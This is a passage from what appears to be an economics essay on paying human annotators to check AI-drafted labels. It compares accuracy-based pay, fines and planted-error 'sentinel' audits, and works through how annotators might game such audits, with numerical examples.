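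The minimum grows without limit as the AI becomes more accurate, but only logarithmically, which is slow enough that few principals would mind. For a risk-neutral annotator, making the AI a hundred times more accurate adds only $1.15 to the minimum. If a real payment rule came close to this bound, incentive collapse would be mostly a theoretical worry.

### One rule for every AI, or a new rule for each?

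The step that requires the inequality to hold for every p assumes that the principal writes one rule and keeps it however good the AI becomes. Collapse is then certain, because with a fixed batch size and fixed payments, there is a limit to how much a given improvement in accuracy can raise expected pay. Checking can improve accuracy by at most p, so the most it can earn the annotator shrinks to zero along with p, while the cost of effort stays the same. This argument needs no assumption about how the marginal payoff behaves. So no such rule can satisfy the inequality down to an error rate of zero, and the logarithmic bound makes sense only for a rule meant to work down to some particular error rate.

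A principal could instead measure the AI's error rate and set a new payment rule for each model. At a single value of p, the inequality determines how steeply pay must rise at one level of accuracy but barely constrains how much the annotator receives there. The principal can therefore use a rule that pays nothing for most results and rises steeply near the top of the accuracy range.

Suppose the principal checks a batch of n labels and pays a prize, B, only if all of them are correct. At accuracy x the annotator wins with probability xⁿ. Setting the marginal gain from effort on each label equal to its marginal cost gives

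B × p × xⁿ⁻¹ = e.

Expected pay per label is B × xⁿ/n, which equals e × x/(np). The table shows the result when the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks and the target effort is 0.5.

| Labels in the batch | Prize if all are correct | Chance of winning at effort 0.5 | Chance of winning unread | Expected pay per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | 99.5% | 99.0% | $49.75 |
| 10 | $52.31 | 95.1% | 90.4% | $4.98 |
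| 50 | $63.92 | 77.8% | 60.5% | $1.00 |
| 100 | $82.13 | 60.6% | 36.6% | $0.50 |

The principal expects to pay $49.75 per batch regardless of its size, so the cost per label falls as batches grow. With 100 labels, an annotator who accepts everything unread expects to win $30.06. One who works at effort 0.5 on every label expects to win $49.75, or $37.25 after subtracting an effort cost of $12.50. No other uniform level of effort gives the annotator a better result, and neither does checking some labels more carefully than others.

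The prize pays an expected 50 cents per label, compared with $1.15 under the logarithmic bound. It can pay less because the principal set the prize at $82.13 for an AI that errs on exactly 1% of tasks. If the error rate falls to 0.5% and the prize stays the same, the annotator's effort drops to about 0.29, even though expected pay rises to 58 cents per label.

The same prize also shows that the proof depends on a second assumption. At an error rate of 5%, the annotator's payoff has one peak near zero effort, worth about 50 cents for the batch, and another at full effort, worth $32. The second is higher because an annotator who takes full care catches every error in this model and is certain to win. The annotator therefore chooses full effort, even though the marginal payoff at effort 0.5 is negative. This one prize keeps effort at 0.5 or more at every error rate of at least 1%, and costs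 less than the theorem's bound at 1%. Yin and colleagues exclude such cases by appealing to "standard curvature conditions", but their stated assumptions about effort, detection and utility do not guarantee those conditions for a nonlinear rule.

No payment rule based on the same n labels is cheaper than the all-or-nothing prize if the annotator is risk-neutral and cannot receive a negative payment. The chance of getting exactly k labels right is proportional to xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and a small rise in accuracy increases it by the largest proportion when k = n. A dollar of expected pay therefore gives the annotator more incentive to check when it is attached to a perfect batch than to any other result. So the lowest possible expected pay per label in the running example is e × x/(np). With a fixed batch size, this grows like 1/p, much faster than the theorem's logarithm.

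The principal can stop that growth only by making the batch larger as the AI improves. With an AI that errs on 0.1% of tasks, a batch of 100 would cost $5 per label, but a batch of 1,000 with a prize of about $824 brings the cost back to 50 cents. Theorem 3.2's conclusion is therefore right for principals who keep their payment rule or batch size fixed, but it does not rule out that a principal who adjusts both can stop the growth.

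### What the batch prize costs elsewhere

To award the $82.13 prize, the principal has to know the true labels of all 100 tasks. If an expert charges $1 to establish each label, verification costs twice the annotator's pay.

Random checking reduces this cost but makes the annotator's pay riskier. The principal could give the annotator 2,000 tasks, check a random 100 of them, and pay about $1,643 if those are all correct. The effort incentive and the expected pay per task are the same as before, and the expert examines only 5% of the labels. But an annotator who works as intended puts in effort worth $250 and still has a 39% chance of receiving nothing. The calculation assumes that annotators don't mind that risk, which is unlikely for people who depend on the income. The contracts studied by Liu and colleagues fall short of the ideal for this reason.

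The prize also works poorly if the answer key is unreliable. Suppose the expert marks 1% of correct labels as wrong. In the 100-label example, even a flawless annotator would then win only 37% of the time. The reward for care shrinks accordingly, and effort falls from 0.5 to about 0.13. The same problem arises if the annotator occasionally changes a right label to a wrong one. Under linear pay, a 1% error in the key would reduce the marginal reward by only 1%. An all-or-nothing prize therefore seems a poor choice for subjective labels, such as a score for how believable a video looks.

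### Fines

Fines would sustain effort without raising the wage bill as the AI improves, and the principal could lower the base pay until the annotator just breaks even. If the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks, base pay of $0.375 per label and a $50 fine for each wrong label keep effort at 0.5. The expected fine is $0.25 per label, so the annotator nets $0.125 on average, which equals the cost of the effort.

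This is the ideal contract in the running example. Liu and colleagues show that if the annotator is risk-neutral and payments have no lower limit, a linear contract always matches what the principal could achieve by observing effort directly, however few items the principal inspects. Their formula gives the same payments here, $0.375 for a correct label and minus $49.625 for a wrong one.

Limited liability rules the contract out, because the fine for one missed error equals the annotator's base pay for about 133 labels. A principal who spot-checked one label in 20 would have to charge $1,000 per error found to keep the same incentive.

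Withholding pay partly solves this problem. If the principal pays only after 1,000 labels, fines can come out of the annotator's $375 in base pay. An annotator at effort 0.5 makes five errors on average and keeps about $125 on average, or slightly more because the deductions cannot exceed $375. About 13% of the time, they make eight or more errors and receive nothing for the batch. The incentive is a little weaker than with full fines because further errors cost nothing once the pay is gone. The perfect-batch prize is the extreme version of this arrangement, in which a single error forfeits everything.

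## How do sentinel audits restore the incentive?

Fines and perfect-batch prizes have to put a large sum at stake because AI errors are rare. Yin and colleagues instead make errors more common by planting some, and they pay a bonus for correcting the planted ones.

The idea of creating a problem and paying someone to find it predates AI labelling. A shop owner who doubts that the guard is watching the till can occasionally take money from it in secret and reward the guard for reporting the loss. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, worked out when a contract can keep a monitor working if the monitor's observations are private and take effort to make. An annotator reviewing AI drafts is this kind of monitor.

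### One task from start to finish

Before the work begins, the principal announces the sentinel rate ρ, the bonus b and the base pay w0. In the running example these are 0.1, $5 and $0.25. Each task then goes through five steps:

1. The principal draws at random whether the task is a sentinel, with probability ρ and independently of every other task.
2. On a sentinel, the annotator sees a wrong AI label for an item whose true label the principal already knows. On an ordinary task, they see whatever the AI produced, which is wrong with probability p.
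3. The annotator chooses an effort level without knowing which kind of task it is, and submits a label.
4. If the task was a sentinel, the principal compares the label with the known answer and pays the bonus if they match. Ordinary tasks earn no bonus.
5. The principal pays the base pay in either case, and removes sentinels from the delivered data.

Read literally, the first step requires the principal to know the true label of every task the draw might pick, in which case the principal would not need annotators. More practically, the principal could keep a stock of items with known labels and insert one whenever the draw calls for a sentinel. The scheme then works only if annotators cannot tell these items from the rest.

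The last step, removing the sentinels, matters because annotators miss some of the planted errors. At effort 0.5, they miss half. If the AI is wrong on 1% of ordinary tasks, 0.5% of the ordinary labels are still wrong after review, but a file that included the sentinels would have 5.45% wrong. Removing the sentinels also means that the principal pays for about 111 tasks to get 100 usable labels. (Unless the text names a source, the figures here and below are calculated from the running example.)

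Yin and colleagues drop the sentinel labels from their statistical estimates too. To estimate an average, they start from the AI's predictions and add the corrections annotators made on ordinary tasks. They divide each correction by 1 − ρ to make up for the tasks lost to sentinels and by q(e) to make up for the errors annotators missed. In the running example, if annotators review every item, each correction has a weight of 1/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 2.2.

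### The effort condition

Theorem 4.1 of Yin and colleagues gives the effort that a rational annotator chooses. They omit the proof, but it is short. The annotator earns the bonus only if the task is a sentinel, which has probability ρ, and they catch the planted error, which has probability q(e). Let μ(b) be the annotator's utility from the bonus, measured so that receiving nothing is worth zero, or μ(0) = 0. The expected payoff from effort is then

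ρ × q(e) × μ(b) − c(e).

Base pay does not appear because the annotator receives it at any effort level. Differentiating with respect to e and setting the result to zero gives the first-order condition

ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e).

As with linear accuracy-based pay, the annotator's marginal payoff never increases with effort, so an effort level that satisfies the condition is their best choice. Yin and colleagues had to assume a property like this for nonlinear accuracy-based pay, but here it follows from their basic assumptions.

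The theorem uses μ(b) by itself, which is correct only if μ(0) = 0 and the annotator values the bonus separately from the base pay. An annotator who cares about total pay compares w0 + b with w0, and the condition becomes

ρ × [μ(w0 + b) − μ(w0)] × q′(e) = c′(e).

For a risk-neutral annotator, the expression in brackets is just b, so nothing changes. For a risk-averse annotator, it is smaller than μ(b), because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has money. Raising base pay therefore weakens the bonus's incentive for this annotator.

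In the running example, the annotator therefore chooses effort e = ρb = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. One task in ten is a sentinel and they catch half the planted errors, so they earn the bonus on 5% of tasks. The expected bonus is $0.25 per task, twice the cost of their effort. Including base pay, the principal spends $0.50 per task at any AI error rate, whereas accuracy-based pay for the same effort costs $49.75 per task when the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks.

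### What happened to the AI's error rate?

Under accuracy-based pay, the first-order condition was R × p × q′(e) = c′(e). The sentinel condition has the same form, with the bonus in place of R and the sentinel rate in place of p. The annotator's pay no longer depends on the labels for ordinary tasks, so the AI's error rate on those tasks does not affect the incentive to check. On sentinels the AI's label is always wrong. The impossibility theorem for accuracy-based pay does not apply, because it covers payments that depend only on which labels are correct, and this payment also depends on where the principal planted an error.

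Annotators therefore no longer need to know p, which was one of the model's less realistic assumptions, but they must believe the announced sentinel rate. An annotator who thinks only one task in 50 is a sentinel will work at effort 0.1, even if the true rate is one in 10.

Most of the scheme's saving comes from planting errors, and the rest comes from paying nothing for labels that the AI got right. Suppose the principal planted the errors but still paid a reward for every correct label. With ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, about 10.9% of the labels shown would be wrong. A reward of $4.59 would then sustain effort of 0.5, at an expected cost of $4.34 per task, compared with $49.75 without planted errors.

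The principal could instead plant no errors and pay a bounty for each genuine AI error that an annotator corrects. At an error rate of 1%, a $50 bounty sustains effort of 0.5. Annotators earn it on 0.5% of tasks, so it costs an average of $0.25 per task, the same as the sentinel bonus. For risk-neutral annotators, then, planted errors don't reduce the average payment below that of a well-chosen bounty. Their advantage is that the principal controls how often they occur. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.1%, the bounty would have to rise to $500, and the principal would need to know that the rate had fallen. Someone would also have to verify the labels that annotators changed.

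If the principal fixed the bounty at $5, effort would be only 0.05 at an error rate of 1%. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, describe the same problem in a model where both parties are AI systems. One, the solver, answers a question, and the other, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a fuller review. If the solver's answer is bad with probability p, the auditor's expected gain from an audit is

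p × r_catch − (1 − p) × r_fp − r_audit,

where r_catch is the reward for catching a bad answer, r_fp the penalty for challenging a good one, and r_audit the cost of the audit. As the solver improves, the first term shrinks while the costs remain, until auditing is no longer worthwhile. Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting the rewards during training as the two systems change their behaviour. A sentinel scheme can leave the rewards alone because the principal sets the frequency of errors.

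Sentinels also reveal effort much better than ordinary gold questions do. In the running example, one sentinel provides a Fisher information of 4 at effort 0.5, while an ordinary gold question provides about 0.02 when the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks. One sentinel is therefore as informative as about 200 ordinary gold questions. The share of sentinels that a group of annotators corrects is a direct estimate of q(e), accurate to within about three percentage points with 1,000 sentinels, so the principal can see roughly how carefully the group is working.

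The result that p has no effect assumes that annotators fix their effort in advance. Real annotators can stop as soon as they find an error, so planning to check further adds less expected effort, because they may stop before then. The error rate then has a small effect again. If the AI is wrong on 1% of ordinary tasks, an annotator plans to keep checking up to an effort of 0.53 unless they find an error, compared with 0.60 if the AI is wrong on 20%. As p approaches zero, the planned effort approaches 0.528, which is still above the original target.

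When effort doesn't depend on the error rate, it stays high even after the AI improves and that much checking is no longer worthwhile. If a missed error costs the principal $10, efficient effort is 0.5 at an error rate of 5% but only 0.1 at 1%. With the $5 bonus still in place, annotators checking the better AI's labels would each spend 12.5 cents' worth of effort per ordinary task to prevent 5 cents of losses. To bring effort down to 0.1, the principal would have to notice the improvement and cut the bonus to $1.

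### How large must the stakes be?

According to Theorem 4.1, effort stays above some positive minimum on every task. This can't be true in general, because the theorem allows a bonus of zero, and even a positive bonus may be too small to make anyone start checking. If detection and cost satisfy the assumptions of Yin and colleagues, the annotator starts only when the first bit of effort gains more than it costs:

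ρ × μ(b) × q′(0) > c′(0).

The assumptions imply that q′(0) is at least 1, because detection rises from 0 to 1 between zero and full effort and rises fastest at the start. The theorem therefore holds if ρμ(b) is greater than c′(0). If c′(0) = 0, as in the running example, it holds for any positive bonus.

With the earlier alternative cost, c(e) = 0.1e + e²/2, and a sentinel rate of ρ = 0.1, annotators do no checking until the bonus b exceeds $1. Above that point, effort is ρb − 0.1, so a $5 bonus gives 0.4 and the target of 0.5 requires $6. The $1 threshold doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, whereas under accuracy-based pay with the same cost, the threshold was $10 at an error rate of 1% and would double each time the error rate halved.

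A fixed cost of starting, F, such as the trouble of opening a source document, requires a different test. An annotator who has opened the document chooses effort ρb, as long as that is no more than 1. This adds (ρb)² to their expected pay and costs (ρb)²/2, leaving (ρb)²/2 to cover F. They open the document only if

ρb ≥ √(2F).

If opening the document costs 2 cents, ρb must be at least 0.2 for annotators to check anything, which means a bonus of at least $2 when ρ is 0.1. Below $2, annotators accept everything unread, and at $2 their effort jumps to 0.2. The $5 bonus in the running example is enough for an opening cost of up to 12.5 cents. If opening the document costs 20 cents, the bonus has to be about $6.32, and effort then jumps from 0 to 0.63, so no bonus produces the target effort of 0.5.

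Huang and colleagues find similar jumps when they relax their assumptions about checking. In one version, the first bit of verification detects almost nothing, and in another it is disproportionately costly. In both, the best level of verification can jump from zero to a substantial amount. An extreme example is q(e) = e², where detection starts slowly and then speeds up. With the usual cost of e²/2, the annotator's payoff from the sentinel bonus is (ρb − 0.5)e². At a sentinel rate of 0.1, a bonus of $4.90 produces no effort and one of $5.10 produces full effort.

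Detection might start slowly because a little information may be worth nothing if it does not change what someone does (Radner and Stiglitz, 1984). Suppose an annotator is 99% sure that the AI's label is right. They skim the table, feel uneasy, and are now 95% sure. They still accept the label, so the skim had no value. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on the kind of information people get. The first small amount always has some value if they choose the most useful information available in each amount and have a real decision to make, but it is almost always worthless if they get the least useful information in each amount.

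These results can both hold because a small amount of information can be either a vague impression or a small chance of finding something decisive. Checking only the year in the emissions task is an example of the second. The year usually matches, but if it doesn't, the AI's figure is clearly wrong. Whitmeyer's results suggest that q′(0) is more likely to be well above zero when annotators can break a task into short checks that could each be decisive than when they have to form an overall judgement, such as whether a video looks believable.

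A bonus can also be too large. In the running example, a $10 bonus at a sentinel rate of 0.1 is already enough to produce an effort of 1, the maximum, and costs the principal $1 per task on average. Raising the bonus to $20 would double that cost without improving the labels.

### Annotators who dislike risk

So far, only the product of the sentinel rate and the bonus has mattered. A risk-neutral annotator works equally hard for a $5 bonus with one sentinel in ten tasks and for a $500 bonus with one in a thousand. The expected payment is $0.25 in both cases. Risk-averse annotators value the rarer bonus less.

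Suppose μ(b) = √b. The first-order condition becomes e = ρ√b, so an effort of 0.5 requires a bonus of 0.25/ρ², and the expected bonus is 0.125/ρ. The last two columns of the table include the $0.25 base pay in the same utility function, so annotators value a bonus of b at √(0.25 + b) − √0.25.

| Sentinel rate | Bonus, risk-neutral | Expected bonus | Bonus, μ(b) = √b | Expected bonus | Bonus, base pay included | Expected bonus |
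|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10.00 | $0.25 | $100.00 | $2.50 | $110.00 | $2.75 |
| 10% | $5.00 | $0.25 | $25.00 | $1.25 | $30.00 | $1.50 |
| 20% | $2.50 | $0.25 | $6.25 | $0.63 | $8.75 | $0.88 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $0.25 | $1.00 | $0.25 | $2.00 | $0.50 |

With μ(b) = √b, cutting the sentinel rate from one task in two to one in ten makes the expected bonus five times as large. The cost matches the risk-neutral cost at a 50% sentinel rate only because √b and b are equal at $1, so the important comparison is how the cost changes down each column. Accuracy-based pay is far more expensive with the same annotators. At an AI error rate of 1%, sustaining effort of 0.5 would require a reward of $2,500 for each correct label.

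With other forms of risk aversion, rare sentinels can cost even more or may not work at all. If μ(b) = log(1 + b), the expected bonus at a sentinel rate of 10% is about $7.37. If μ(b) = 1 − exp(−b), utility never reaches 1 however large the bonus, so effort always stays below ρ, and no bonus could produce effort of 0.1 at a sentinel rate of 10%. Yin and colleagues allow utility functions of this kind, so the principal cannot always make up for rare sentinels by paying more.

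These calculations probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary piecework, because the model applies the utility function to each task separately. An annotator who does 200 tasks in the running example earns ten bonuses on average, with a standard deviation of about three, so they earn $50 in bonuses, give or take $15, on top of $50 in base pay. Someone who thinks about daily or weekly earnings would care much less about the risk in any single task. The risk would matter more to them if the principal used one sentinel in a thousand tasks and a $500 bonus, because they would then usually earn no bonus in 200 tasks.

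The principal has to guess how annotators value money, and may misjudge it. In a simulation, Yin and colleagues set the payments as if annotators valued each dollar of bonus fully, but the simulated annotators valued it at only 25% to 75%. Effort fell in proportion, which in the running example would mean to between 0.125 and 0.375. Their method still produced narrower confidence intervals (the ranges of uncertainty around the estimates) than methods that ignored incentives. But the discount was the same for small and large bonuses, so the simulation does not test risk aversion. In practice, the principal could detect the shortfall from the share of sentinels corrected and raise the bonus.

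### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Annotators in the emissions study caught a much smaller share of the errors that required accounting knowledge than of the simple slips. Yin and colleagues extend their model to cover such differences by sorting tasks into difficulty levels. The detection probability, sentinel rate, bonus and cost of making a sentinel can vary by level, and the first-order condition holds separately for each level.

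Suppose that detection is q(e) = e on easy tasks but only 0.5e on hard ones, where even full effort catches just half the errors. (This departs from the model's assumption that full effort catches every error.) With a sentinel rate of 0.1 and a $5 bonus on both kinds of task, an annotator who can tell them apart chooses effort 0.5 on easy tasks and 0.25 on hard ones, and so catches half the errors on easy tasks and one in eight on hard ones. Difficulty reduces detection both because the same effort finds fewer errors and because annotators respond by making less effort.

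To get half the errors on the hard tasks corrected, the principal would need to offer a $20 bonus on those tasks, which would raise the expected payment from $0.25 to $1 per task. The principal could also keep the $5 bonus and raise the sentinel rate on hard tasks to 40%, but would then have to discard many more of the submitted labels.

The extension assumes that effort costs the same on every task. Huang and colleagues let the cost rise with difficulty, and in their example the hardest task costs three times as much to check as the easiest. If effort cost three times as much on a task in the running example, the bonus would have to be $15 to sustain effort of 0.5.

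Yin and colleagues also suggest using the AI's confidence as a guide to difficulty and offering larger bonuses where it is low. Unlike a uniform bonus, this would help direct effort to tasks where the AI is more likely to be wrong. They propose dividing the budget among the difficulty levels and then choosing the best scheme within each, but leave the best overall policy to future work.

An annotator's incentive depends on the sentinel rate among tasks that look like the one in front of them. Because known answers to hard tasks cost more to obtain, a principal might plant errors only in easy ones. If half the tasks are easy and 10% of all tasks are sentinels, the rate is 20% on easy tasks and zero on hard ones. With the $5 bonus, annotators who can tell the two apart take full care on the easy tasks and accept the hard ones unread. They would correct every sentinel, so the principal would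 see a perfect score.

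## Can the bonus be earned without real checking?

The sentinel bonus rewards annotators for correcting planted errors, in the hope that they can only do so by checking every task. But annotators may find shortcuts. They might recognise the sentinels, reverse labels without reading them, or ask another AI to look for mistakes. The principal would then see a high sentinel score and receive badly checked labels. (Unless the text names a source, the figures below are calculations from the running example.)

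### Making a believable mistake

The easiest way to make a sentinel is to take an item with a known true label and alter the AI's label before the annotator sees it. In the emissions task, the principal could change 533 to 353, or show the figure for the wrong year. Yin and colleagues point out that this works at scale and keeps the usual look of an AI draft, but that the planted errors have to resemble the AI's own. This can be difficult because a script can swap two digits much more easily than it can imitate a misreading of an accounting rule. Annotators in the emissions study caught 82% of the slips but only 31% of the accounting errors, so if the principal planted only slips, a high sentinel score would be little evidence that annotators catch accounting errors.

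Yin and colleagues argue that the mismatch matters less when finding an error takes much more work than fixing it. In proofreading, an annotator has to read the whole text to find either planted or natural mistakes, so a bonus for finding a planted mistake still rewards careful reading, even if the mistake is easy to fix. This is true only if planted and natural mistakes require equally careful reading to find. Someone can spot a misspelt name in an AI-written summary without opening the source, but has to check the source to catch a plausible claim that it contradicts.

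The principal can also reuse genuine AI mistakes that annotators corrected in the past. Yin and colleagues consider these the hardest to recognise as sentinels, because they have no special pattern, but the principal needs a stock of them. If the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks and annotators work at effort 0.5, a batch of 10,000 ordinary tasks yields only 50 corrected mistakes, and somebody has to confirm that the corrections are right. A sentinel rate of 10% requires about 1,100 sentinels for that batch, so each past mistake would have to be shown to about 22 different annotators. As the AI improves, it produces fewer mistakes to reuse, and the old ones may stop resembling its current errors.

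The stock also leaves out the errors that nobody caught. Suppose half of the AI's errors in the emissions task are slips and half are accounting errors, and annotators catch them at the rates above. They catch 56.5% of all errors, but slips make up 73% of the ones they correct. If the principal reuses these corrected errors as sentinels, annotators will catch 68% of them, so the principal will overestimate the share of natural errors they catch. An expert could avoid this bias by labelling a random sample of tasks and keeping every AI error, but at an error rate of 1% that means labelling about 100 tasks for each sentinel.

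Some principals cannot alter the AI's output, for example because another company controls the assistant. Yin and colleagues suggest that these principals add tasks the AI gets wrong, but consider this less suitable because the added tasks may change the mix of data. Removing these sentinels before delivering the data solves that problem, but annotators may still notice that the added tasks look different. If the AI fails mainly on blurred photographs, annotators may learn to check those and accept the AI's labels for the rest.

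Yin and colleagues also suggest mixing altered labels, which can be made in large numbers, with past mistakes, which are more realistic. If annotators correct far more of the altered labels than of the past mistakes, the principal also has a warning that the altered ones are too easy.

### How wrong should a number be?

Yin and colleagues note that a careful annotator could reasonably accept a number with a small planted error as close enough, while a large error may be obvious without any effort.

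Suppose annotators check the length of an object in a photograph. A careful annotator's own measurements vary with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, so the annotator changes the AI's figure only if the two differ by more than 4 pixels. If the principal plants an error of 3 pixels, even a careful annotator will change the figure only 31% of the time. This reduces the chance of earning a bonus, so effort falls from 0.5 to about 0.15. If the error were 8 pixels, the careful annotator would change the figure 98% of the time.

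An error of 100 pixels, by contrast, is too easy to catch. Suppose effort of 0.1 is always enough to catch it, while catching every natural error still takes full effort. Annotators then stop at 0.1, because further effort can't raise their pay. They earn the bonus on every sentinel but catch only 10% of natural errors. This happens even if they don't know in advance which tasks are sentinels.

The principal must also decide how close a corrected number has to be to earn the bonus. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how believable a video looks, two careful people may differ by a point. Changing a 4 to a 3 is therefore a poor sentinel, and changing it to a 1 may be too obvious. Yin and colleagues' simulation with numerical labels, which used incomes in California, does not test these choices because the simulated annotators, as in the main experiment, either accept the AI's figure or replace it with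 the true one.

### When annotators suspect a sentinel

Annotators may also have reason to suspect that a task is a sentinel before they check it, for instance because the planted label has a slightly different format or the item comes from an older document. Their effort then depends on how likely they think it is that this task is a sentinel, rather than on the announced rate.

Call this belief r. The annotator now expects to earn the bonus with probability r × q(e) instead of ρ × q(e), so r replaces ρ in the earlier effort condition, as Yin and colleagues find:

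r × μ(b) × q′(e) = c′(e).

In the running example, this gives e = rb, up to the maximum of 1. To find r, suppose annotators have learned that a cue appears on a share s of sentinels and a share t of ordinary tasks. By Bayes' rule, when they see the cue,

r = ρs / [ρs + (1 − ρ)t].

When they don't see it, 1 − s and 1 − t replace s and t.

The table shows what happens with a sentinel rate of 10%, a $5 bonus, and a cue that marks 80% of sentinels and 10% of ordinary tasks.

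| What the annotator sees | Share of sentinels | Share of ordinary tasks | Belief that the task is a sentinel | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 80% | 10% | 47% | 1 |
| No cue | 20% | 90% | 2.4% | 0.12 |

Annotators correct 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 82%, of the sentinels. If natural errors carry the cue as often as other ordinary tasks do, annotators catch 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.12, or about 21%, of natural errors. The expected bonus rises from 25 to 41 cents per task, so the principal pays more than before, while annotators catch less than half as many natural errors.

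The sentinel score also misleads a principal who divides by it to correct a statistic for missed errors, as in the method of Yin and colleagues. If the principal assumes the detection probability is 82% when it is really 21%, the estimate removes only a quarter of the AI's bias. If the AI overstated an approval rate by 4 percentage points, the estimate would still be about 3 points too high.

Yin and colleagues tested a milder case by repeating their simulation of an approval survey with the annotators' belief set at 0.8ρ. In the running example, effort on ordinary tasks would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The simulation's estimates became somewhat less precise, but remained more precise than those from the comparison methods.

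If annotators recognised about 22% of sentinels for certain and could not tell the rest from ordinary tasks, then at a sentinel rate of 10% they would give each ordinary task a 0.8ρ chance of being a sentinel. They would correct 53% of sentinels and 40% of natural errors, so the sentinel score would be only moderately misleading. With the cue in the table, the average belief on ordinary tasks is not much lower, at 0.69ρ, but annotators catch about half as many natural errors. This is because much of that belief falls on the marked tasks, where annotators are already checking as carefully as they can.

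According to Yin and colleagues, the incentive fails only if annotators can identify sentinels perfectly, because any belief above zero supports some effort. That is true in the running example, where the first bit of effort costs nothing. But suppose opening the source document costs 2 cents, so that an annotator opens it only if rb is at least 0.2. On the unmarked tasks rb is 0.12, so they would accept all of those tasks unread. They would then catch only 10% of natural errors while still correcting 80% of sentinels.

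If the principal tried to offset the cue with a larger bonus, the bonus would have to rise to about $18.40 to get half the natural errors corrected, at an expected cost of $1.64 per task. Removing the cue, or adding it to ordinary tasks, would be much cheaper. The principal can also slow annotators' learning of the cue by reporting bonuses as a total at the end of a batch, because an annotator who is told about each bonus right away finds out which tasks were sentinels. Annotators who compare notes would learn the cue faster.

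Some cues are harmless. If the same cue also marked 80% of natural errors, annotators would catch 82% of those too, and a high sentinel score would be accurate. This could happen if the AI is often wrong on blurred photographs and the principal uses blurred photographs as sentinels. It is therefore more important that sentinels look like natural errors than that they look like ordinary tasks.

### Reversing every label

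When there are only two possible labels, annotators can earn the bonus without recognising sentinels. The AI's label on a sentinel is wrong by design, so the other label must be right. An annotator who always reverses the AI's label therefore earns the bonus on every sentinel with no effort. In the running example, this is 0.1 × $5, or $0.50 per task. Base pay is the same either way, but checking at effort 0.5 leaves a net gain of only $0.125.

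If the AI is wrong on 1% of ordinary tasks, reversing every AI label makes 99% of the ordinary labels wrong but still produces a perfect sentinel score. A larger bonus does not help, because an annotator who checks can at most earn the bonus on every sentinel, and one who reverses every label earns the same amount without checking.

Yin and colleagues exclude this strategy by assuming in their model that annotators never change a correct label, and their simulated annotators follow the same rule. The approval survey in the main experiment has two labels, so real annotators who cared only about the bonus would do best by reversing every label.

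A principal would surely notice someone who changed 100% of the labels, since an honest annotator at effort 0.5 changes about 5.5% of the labels they see, most of them on sentinels. Someone who reversed 5.5% at random to avoid suspicion would earn less than 3 cents per task. A limit on the number of changes therefore removes most of the temptation, but the principal has to know roughly how often the AI is wrong to set it.

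A more systematic remedy is for the principal to mix in control items, which are audited tasks that the AI labeled correctly. The principal could reward annotators for leaving these labels alone, but would have to pay at least 37.5 cents more per task to make checking as attractive as reversing every label. A cheaper option is to tie each sentinel bonus to some control items and withhold it if the annotator changes any of them. This removes the bonus for reversing everything without reducing it for annotators who check honestly and leave correct labels alone.

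An annotator could still reverse only some of the labels. If they reverse each one with probability z, and each bonus depends on m control items, they expect

ρ × b × z × (1 − z)ᵐ

per task. With one control item, the best choice is to reverse half the labels at random, which earns 12.5 cents, exactly as much as honest checking. Combining the two is slightly better still. An annotator who works at effort 0.19 and reverses 38% of the labels in which they find no error earns 13.6 cents after the cost of effort.

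With two control items, the most that random reversal can earn is 7.4 cents, and no combination of checking and reversal beats honest checking at effort 0.5. Several bonuses can depend on the same control items, so the principal doesn't need twice as many control items as sentinels. For example, a batch of 200 tasks with 20 sentinels might have ten control items, with each bonus depending on two of them chosen at random. The principal would then pay for about 118 tasks to get 100 usable labels, compared with 111 without control items. Both kinds of item can come from the same set of tasks with known answers, because the principal makes a control item by showing a correct AI label and a sentinel by altering it.

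Annotators can also forfeit bonuses through honest mistakes. Because each bonus is tied to two control items, an annotator who wrongly changes 2% of right labels would lose about 4% of their bonuses. A bonus of about $5.20 would make up for that loss. This rule is much more forgiving than one that cancels every bonus in a batch when a single control item is altered. With ten control items, the same annotator would then lose all their bonuses about 18% of the time.

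### More than two labels

Blind reversal works less well with more than two labels, because knowing that the AI is wrong no longer reveals the right label. With K equally plausible labels, a random replacement is correct on an average of one sentinel in K − 1. This strategy earns the annotator an average of 25 cents per task with three labels, 12.5 cents with five, and 5.6 cents with ten. With six or more labels, honest checking pays better than replacing every label without reading the task.

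But annotators who check a label and find no error would still be tempted to replace it with a guess. They cannot earn a bonus by keeping the AI's label but might earn one by changing it, and without control items a wrong guess carries no penalty. With ten labels, an annotator who guesses in this way works at effort 0.44 and expects a net gain of 15.4 cents per task, compared with 12.5 cents for one who keeps the AI's label. The guesser would also overwrite every correct label in the batch, because those labels have no errors to find.

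More labels therefore reduce the problem but do not remove it. Each bonus requires two control items when there are two labels, but only one when there are three or more equally plausible labels. Many labels give less protection if some alternatives are much more likely than others. An annotator who is told that an animal is not a wolf may have a good chance of being right by guessing "dog", even if the list contains a hundred species.

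If the annotator has to type in a number, a blind guess is almost never right. Half the annotators in the emissions study only had to click "incorrect", so a bonus for rejecting wrong labels would have encouraged them to reject labels without checking. Annotators who also had to supply the right figure could not have earned the bonus that way, but they tended to reject fewer labels.

### Asking another AI

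An annotator could paste the task into a chatbot and look more closely only if the chatbot's answer differs from the AI draft. Several recent sources suggest that paid online workers use chatbots, although none measures how often annotators use them to check AI labels.

For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. They had no independent record of who had used AI, and the Mechanical Turk figure may include some people who ticked "yes" to using AI without reading the question.

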